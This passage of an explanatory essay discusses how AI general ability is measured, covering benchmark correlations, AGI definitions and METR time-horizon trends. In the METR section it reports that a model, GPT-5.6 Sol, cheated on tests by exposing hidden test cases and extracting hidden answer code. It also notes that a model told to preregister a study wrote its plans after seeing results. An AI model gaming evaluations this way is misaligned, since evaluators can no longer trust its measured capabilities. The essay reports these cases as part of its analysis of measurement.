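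Benchmarks meet the first condition well and the second rather poorly. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks within a category and 0.68 across categories. Zhu found that four benchmarks meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a factor of their own, although they might be expected to differ from academic questions. Benchmark makers have often not checked construct validity. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of it.

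The choice of tests also affects the result. If every model scores zero on a test, or every model gets full marks, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. METR's request that models design new evaluations of AI comes close to this, since its staff considered none of the designs useful. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that all models lack, however important it is. The choice of questions within a test matters too. Before their analysis, Ilić and Gignac dropped questions whose scores did not correlate with scores on the rest of the test. This is a normal way to make a test more reliable, but it also removes the questions that fit a single ability least well.

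### One shared ability or many that improve together

Two skills can be perfectly correlated without depending on the same underlying ability. Children whose parents can afford lessons may be better at both swimming and the violin, although practising one does nothing for the other. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether correlated test scores reflect a general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary of test scores from the general factor as a real capacity that causes them, and someone can accept the summary while rejecting the capacity. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that scores will correlate without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests draw on some of the same ones.

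Epoch AI describes two possible worlds for language models. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each skill separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

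There is some evidence for both the deep world and the contingent world. Early language models learned to predict text and, with no further specialisation, outperformed programs built for particular language tasks, which fits the deep world. The Claudiness component fits the contingent world better, and so does the fact that developers now spend money on specialised training data for particular industries. Epoch considers neither conclusive, since developers might buy specialised data even if its benefits spread widely.

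Epoch suggests looking for a test of something unusual, with questions the models haven't seen in training, and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Epoch also suspects that people pay more attention to tests on which the top models do badly, so the unusual tests that become well known may not be typical.

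The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used are a step in this direction, with mixed results. Models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one part, an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a grid. That figure is based on at most ten models, so it is very imprecise and compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

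The difference between the two worlds matters most for forecasts. In the deep world, progress on tasks that are easy to train would carry over to those that are not. In the contingent world, models could still become good at nearly everything, but only if developers kept funding work on each improvement, and skills that nobody knows how to train would lag.

### Predicting an untested skill

Predicting a score does not require knowing which explanation is correct. Zhu tested prediction by hiding each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and estimating its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some other statistical methods.

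This is good evidence that people can extrapolate from one benchmark to another of a familiar kind. It is weaker evidence for extrapolating from exams to jobs, because the eleven benchmarks always included the other three professional ones. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four professional benchmarks at once. Even that would have tested only predictions of benchmark scores, not of how well a model does the work.

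Predicting one model's performance from one test is also much less certain than you might expect from the large percentages. If scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average on one task is ahead of about 84% of models. With a correlation of 0.64, the average that Kearns found, that model still has about a 20% chance of being below average on another task. With a correlation of 0.48, his figure after controlling for size, the chance is about 29%.

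The same correlations limit how much several successes can add to one. Krakauer calculates an effective number of dimensions,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the successive principal components. The result is 1 if a single component accounts for everything, and equals the number of tests if they are all uncorrelated. For his five benchmarks it is about 1.2, or 1.6 after removing the time trend. A model that sets records on all five has therefore provided much less evidence of breadth than five unrelated successes would.

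Finally, correlations measure how models compare with one another, not whether any of them is good enough. If every model's score on a test fell by 30 points, the correlations would not change. The general factor is therefore a reason to expect the top models on Epoch's index to beat the others at an untested job, but not to expect them to do it adequately. In Hong's trial, the top two did not perform adequately.

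## Uneven abilities and what counts as human-level

A model can outrank every other model and still be far worse than people at some tasks. Researchers say such a model has a jagged profile, meaning that some of its abilities are far above human level and others are far below it. According to The Indian Express, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that some things work extremely well by human standards and others fail badly, and that "it's not always obvious which is which".

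In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they told him to walk, even though he had said he needed to take his car there.

Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. Ilić and Gignac found that models' test scores were more closely correlated than people's, but both claims can be true because those correlations only compare models with one another. Every model could be better than most adults at mathematics and worse than most children at common sense, and the models that scored higher in mathematics could still score higher in common sense.

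Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as human-level depends partly on whether its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. In an exam they can, since a student who loses ten marks on geometry can regain them on algebra. But an interpreter whose job requires Japanese can't make up for not knowing it by speaking excellent Portuguese. Anyone who combines uneven abilities into a single score for general ability has to decide how far strengths in some areas can offset weaknesses in others.

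### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The team included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models.

Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and divides those into narrow ones, such as induction. The team chose ten broad abilities, made each worth 10 points, and set tasks for the narrow abilities within them. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

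| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information from recent experience. In one sample task, the system must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Both models scored zero on every part of this ability. They did better at retrieving what they had learned in training, but earned all of those points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil. They earned none for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

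The total can't show progress beyond the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved important new theorems would get no extra points. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, but two graders might reach different totals.

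Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Adding up the scores ignores this limit, because a point gained on the strongest ability raises the total as much as a point gained on the weakest.

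### Penalising weak abilities

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a way of combining the scores that penalises very weak abilities. He calls the absence of such weaknesses "coherence", though "balance" is a clearer word for it, since people also speak of the coherence of an agent's goals. His measure uses the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, this is

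M_p = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*).

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the scores) replaces it. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. If both scores were 50, all three would be 50.

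Fourati does not choose a single value of *p*. He calculates the mean for values from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve as his combined measure. For GPT-5 this is 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 58%. (The original average is 57%. Fourati's figure would follow from a working memory score of 50% instead of 40%.)

GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes the geometric mean of its ten scores zero, however good the other nine are. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a floor of one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the other nine scores in the original paper are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.0073. Multiplying this by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.15, or 15%. With a floor of 1%, the same calculation gives 39%.

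| GPT-5 | Fourati's figures | Original scores, floor of one millionth | Original scores, floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 15% | 39% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Combined measure | 24% | 23% | 36% |

The model's performance is the same in the last two columns. Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but no memory test could distinguish a competence of one millionth from one thousandth. Each tenfold reduction in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth, and the data don't determine how low the floor should be. The 24% is therefore not a measurement of GPT-5 in the way that its score on each ability is.

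Fourati supports the 24% figure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on these puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average score across ten abilities are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

His broader point does not depend on the floor. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 60%, while the combined measure would rise from 23% to about 54%. That jump is so large partly because the floor is tiny. But a system that could remember last week's work would probably be much more useful than the ordinary average suggests.

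The penalty can also be too harsh. With Fourati's floor, a deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks on everything else would have a geometric mean of 25%, which is absurd as a measure of that person's general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the test-makers divide the abilities, since almost anyone would score zero on some part if the parts were small enough. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for it falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts count equally, because the model scored zero on one small part.

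### People as the yardstick

According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Google DeepMind researchers list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning and social cognition. They suggest that an AGI should at least match the median adult in every faculty, not just on average across them. The median would come from a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

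Matching the median adult on all ten faculties is a much higher standard than being as capable as a typical adult. Half of adults are above the median on any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5, roughly the average between human intelligence tests, about one in eleven would be. So a system could fail this test and still have a more even profile than most people. The rule can still make sense for AI, because a company with many employees can give each task to someone who is good at it, whereas copies of one model all have the same gaps.

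In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) raises the more basic objection that people would be a poor standard for generality even with a fixed comparison group, because they are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They are good at the tasks that their surroundings have prepared them for, and fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. He concludes that a claim about generality must specify a range of tasks, a measure of success, and the time, computing power and tools allowed.

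The time limit alone can reverse a comparison between AI agents and human experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stanford University report on a set of AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now out of date, but the time limit can still change the result of such comparisons.

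Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human profile by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. The profile helps reveal gaps that AI developers might not think to test for, such as memory over several days. However, a model's abilities may be structured differently from a person's, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had a different pattern of difficulty from people. The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Auditory processing counts for as much as mathematics, which makes sense for describing a human mind but not for deciding whether a system could do an accountant's job.

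A human profile is therefore useful for finding a system's weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how much each one matters. It also doesn't show when a system becomes important to the world. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI.

### Whether tools repair a weakness or hide it

A system that can't store memories can still keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. One is to put everything the model might need, such as all the code of a large program, into the text it reads before each answer. Another is to let it search a database, which reduces hallucinations. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these methods create a brittle illusion of general ability. They think relying on long texts fails for work that requires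 days or weeks of accumulated experience. Very long texts also take a lot of computation to process and can overload the model's attention.

A 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which Margondai and colleagues discuss, gives a reason to be more generous. A man called Otto uses a notebook to store what other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook can be part of his thinking, as long as it is reliably available and easy to consult, and he trusts it without checking. If Otto with his notebook can count as remembering an address, it seems unfair to deny the same of a model with its files.

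However, a model that sometimes states falsehoods confidently may also write them into its notes and rely on them later. Notes also preserve some kinds of knowledge badly. For example, a new employee who forgot everything overnight and read a file of notes each morning could find a client's address in the file. But if she had learned to tell from a client's tone when he was about to leave, she might not be able to write that down in a form she could use the next day.

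The same tool may repair a weakness for one task and hide it for another. To find out which, testers can compare the system and its tool with people who have the missing ability, on tasks long enough for that ability to matter, and include the cost. The result also depends on the quality of the tool. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between turns. Memory within one game is different from memory across months, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that what Astra learns is lost when a run ends.

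Whether to allow tools depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers have reason to leave them out when studying how a model works, but they should provide the best tools available when measuring what it can do in the world, since people also work with notebooks and search engines.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release in November 2026. He asked whether it met one definition of AGI, being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. He answered "almost" and called the model "Jagged AGI".

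He gave it several large projects, each with a short instruction:

- **Games for a keyboard.** Mollick owned a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, and knew of no public instructions for programming it. The model read the code of the two apps that control it, worked out how to set the lights and read the controls, and wrote six playable games at the first attempt.
- **A business.** He asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped the trial before the business launched.
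- **A literature course.** The model rebuilt a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a web page for each of 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors when he checked it himself and with other AI systems.
- **A research paper.** The model chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote the analysis. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper better, on a first read, than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

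The faults Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgement. The first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. The research paper grew to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a method before seeing the results. It did not, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results.

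The model did not notice any of the problems with the course, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed them out. He was not always sure whether a problem came from the model, from his instructions, or only from a difference in taste.

These are one informed user's observations, not a controlled test. Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results, with no blind comparison to human experts' work. He never saw whether the business would earn money, and no human has fully checked the research. The trials are better evidence of what the model can produce than of how often it succeeds or whether anyone could rely on it without supervising it.

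They do show a gap in the ten-ability score. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing, which covers grammar, comprehension, clarity and organisation. None of the ten abilities directly includes recognising that a paper is too long or a course is dull, so a model could get full marks across the whole Hendrycks profile and still need an editor to notice such faults.

### Whether AGI has arrived

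In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Information Age, he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer. A few days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips Astra was trained on, declared that AGI had arrived.

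Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester reports. Marcus had already denied that Astra was AGI before its release, when OpenAI announced that it had solved ten open mathematical problems. His essay *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* calls the model amazing but accuses its admirers of the fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of a part is true of the whole. A system that is great at some mathematics need not be great at every kind of mathematics, let alone at everything. Marcus's colleague Ernest Davis asked how many problems OpenAI had tried, since ten successes in ten attempts would mean much more than ten in 11,000.

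Brockman and Marcus agree that current models are uneven. Earlier in 2026, according to R&D World, Brockman said that models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones. He expected AGI itself to be jagged, with a minimum level of ability that covered almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over which people and tasks to use for comparison, and whether a serious weakness disqualifies a system:

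| Definition | Comparison group | Range of tasks | Does one severe weakness disqualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | The median adult with a secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | No |
| Brockman | Unspecified | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | Only if it affects more than a few such tasks |
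| Mollick | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Not by itself |

Forrester's own definition of AGI requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. Forrester concludes that AGI is here but "barely competent". It also accuses Marcus of unfairly raising his standard for AGI, because he helped to write the Hendrycks definition but now points to ten much harder tasks from a bet he made in 2024. Forrester thinks some of these tasks would require superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the bet as a test for AGI. But Marcus could deny that Astra is AGI without relying on the bet, because the Hendrycks definition requires full marks for long-term memory storage, and Forrester says Astra retains nothing it has learned once a run ends.

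Brockman's claim is doubtful even by his own standard. By OpenAI's October estimate, its agents still finished fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Those tasks are a small part of what people do on computers, but a system that could do almost any computer work should manage most of them. Newer models also fell short in Hong's trial.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but people would still disagree about the facts if everyone stopped using it. Marcus believes that success in mathematics and coding will spread less widely than many people expect. Answers in both fields are easy to check, and developers can easily generate unlimited practice problems with answers known to be correct, which is impossible for most work. Brockman expects one general model to handle nearly all intellectual work on a computer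 within a couple of years. Better scores in mathematics and coding do little to show which view is right, since both men expect them. A model that detected, without being told, that its course was dull or its paper too long would be stronger evidence.

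## Extending measured trends to longer tasks and real work

Brockman's forecast about computer work, like most forecasts of AI, assumes that recent progress will continue. Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Since 2019 the horizon of the best models has grown from seconds to about a working week, and at the same pace it would soon reach months and then years. How much that would mean depends on how METR measures the horizon and how closely its tasks resemble real work.

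### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people on tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, describes 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, all marked by a program. A three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

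Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so it reflects how long the task takes someone who can do it. Excluding the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. For 21 tasks, METR used its researchers' estimates instead.

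Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of β. If β is 1, a model with a 60-minute horizon would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, came close to this curve.

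The name "time horizon" is easy to misread. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently. A model might take ten minutes on a task that takes a person five hours, or all night on one that a person would finish in a morning.

The result also depends on which people METR times. When Kwa and colleagues used real fixes to METR's own software as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor an hour could take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take roughly an hour for a competent person who is new to the project.

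### Competing doubling times

To find the growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

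With Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and tested 14 models again. The doubling time turned out to depend heavily on where the line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original values for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

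A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by less than four in a year, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Progress may really have accelerated in 2024, but the recent trend line is fitted to few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. Switching to the new task suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

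The latest figure lies between these. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

A working month of 167 hours is just over two doublings from a 40-hour working week. Starting from Astra's release in September 2026, a model would reach it in about 7 months at the latest rate, or 14 months at the rate of Kwa and colleagues. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 20 months at the latest rate, or 38 at the slower one. The gap between the two estimates therefore grows from about 7 months to about 18.

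### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate the 50% point well only if a model fails a good number of tasks. If the model solves nearly all of them, the point lies beyond the data. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that 66 tasks in the suite take a person less than a minute, which makes them nearly useless for comparing current models.

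The uncertainty has grown along with the horizons. Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of a model released two months earlier, but that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

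| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Errors in method are small compared with these intervals. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

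Cheating did more damage. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model packed code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and each gave a different horizon:

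| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible way to assess the model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, Sol cannot be new evidence that the trend continued.

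The November suite includes longer tasks. Faisal describes their lengths as estimates, so some of the uncertainty about the newest horizons comes from people guessing how long a task would take.

### Capability without a natural scale

Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not answer Lewis's objection that capability has no scale like Celsius. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks need not be the same amount of progress as going from two hours to four.

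Someone who says AI is improving exponentially and someone who says it is improving steadily may be describing the same progress in different units. The time horizon grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, and both rank the models in the same order. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rises roughly linearly.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's scale with its own data on 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible rising curve, *f*:

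log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log *t*),

where α is the AI system's ability. The data then determine how difficulty rises with human time. Their curve was close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system that can do a two-minute task can usually do a half-hour one too. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Their version also predicted results that they had held back better than the version they used as a baseline, which came from METR's own research.

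The flat stretch affects the doubling times. GPT-4's horizon was within it in March 2023, and o1's, at about 40 minutes, had just passed it in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 therefore came in a range where the horizon was easier to lengthen. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, for tasks that take between a week and a year.

Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) praised the care that went into METR's tasks but made a more basic criticism, that human time is a flawed premise for measuring their difficulty. For some tasks, human time does not match difficulty for AI. People solve simple spatial puzzles in seconds that AI systems fail, and long sums take people hours but a computer almost no time. Within METR's software tasks, though, Nguyen and Fithian found human time to be a good guide to difficulty overall. Human time would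 need a separate check before anyone used it to measure difficulty in law or nursing.

Epoch's index infers task difficulty from the models' own results instead of from how long tasks take humans. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), compares two estimates of the index's growth. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A single index can hide different rates in different fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives Astra the top overall score of 166 but places it three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

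Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This is better evidence than a line drawn by eye, but rescaling a measure could still turn an accelerating trend into a straight line. The same caution applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, because that rate is measured in points per year, and a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same progress as one lower down.

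### Reliability and the half-life model

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so forecasters want to use the 50% horizon to estimate how long a task a model can complete 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed doing this by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

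In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas the model predicts 0.322 × 137, or 44 minutes, at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a measured 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

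| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Across these three models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. A prediction of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon based on Ord's ratio would have been off by a factor of more than three.

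One likely reason is that some tasks are riskier per minute than others, a possibility Ord himself raises. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20, a ratio of 0.21. The difficult half pulls the success rate below 80% early on, and the easy half slows its decline after that. A model with a jagged profile should therefore have a short 80% horizon compared with its 50% one. Users of such a model would gain more from learning which tasks to give it than from keeping all tasks short.

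The 80% values are also less precise than they look. All three fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that length hardly affects difficulty, so a small change in ability could shift them a lot. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days from 2019 to 2025, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. More recent models can exceed half an hour. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 14 hours on cybersecurity tasks when it allowed enough tokens.

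Horizons at higher success rates can only be estimated from theory. Ord's ratio for 99% success is about 1/70, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to about 35 minutes. If this ratio is too high, as his ratio for 80% was, the real horizon is even shorter. Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that probably favour AI. In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists: a program can mark every task, none requires dealing with other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

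METR's data support part of his criticism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. So the horizon probably overstates the length of real tasks that models can do, but its growth rate may still apply to them. But even the messiest tasks in the study were scored automatically, so the comparison could not cover work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

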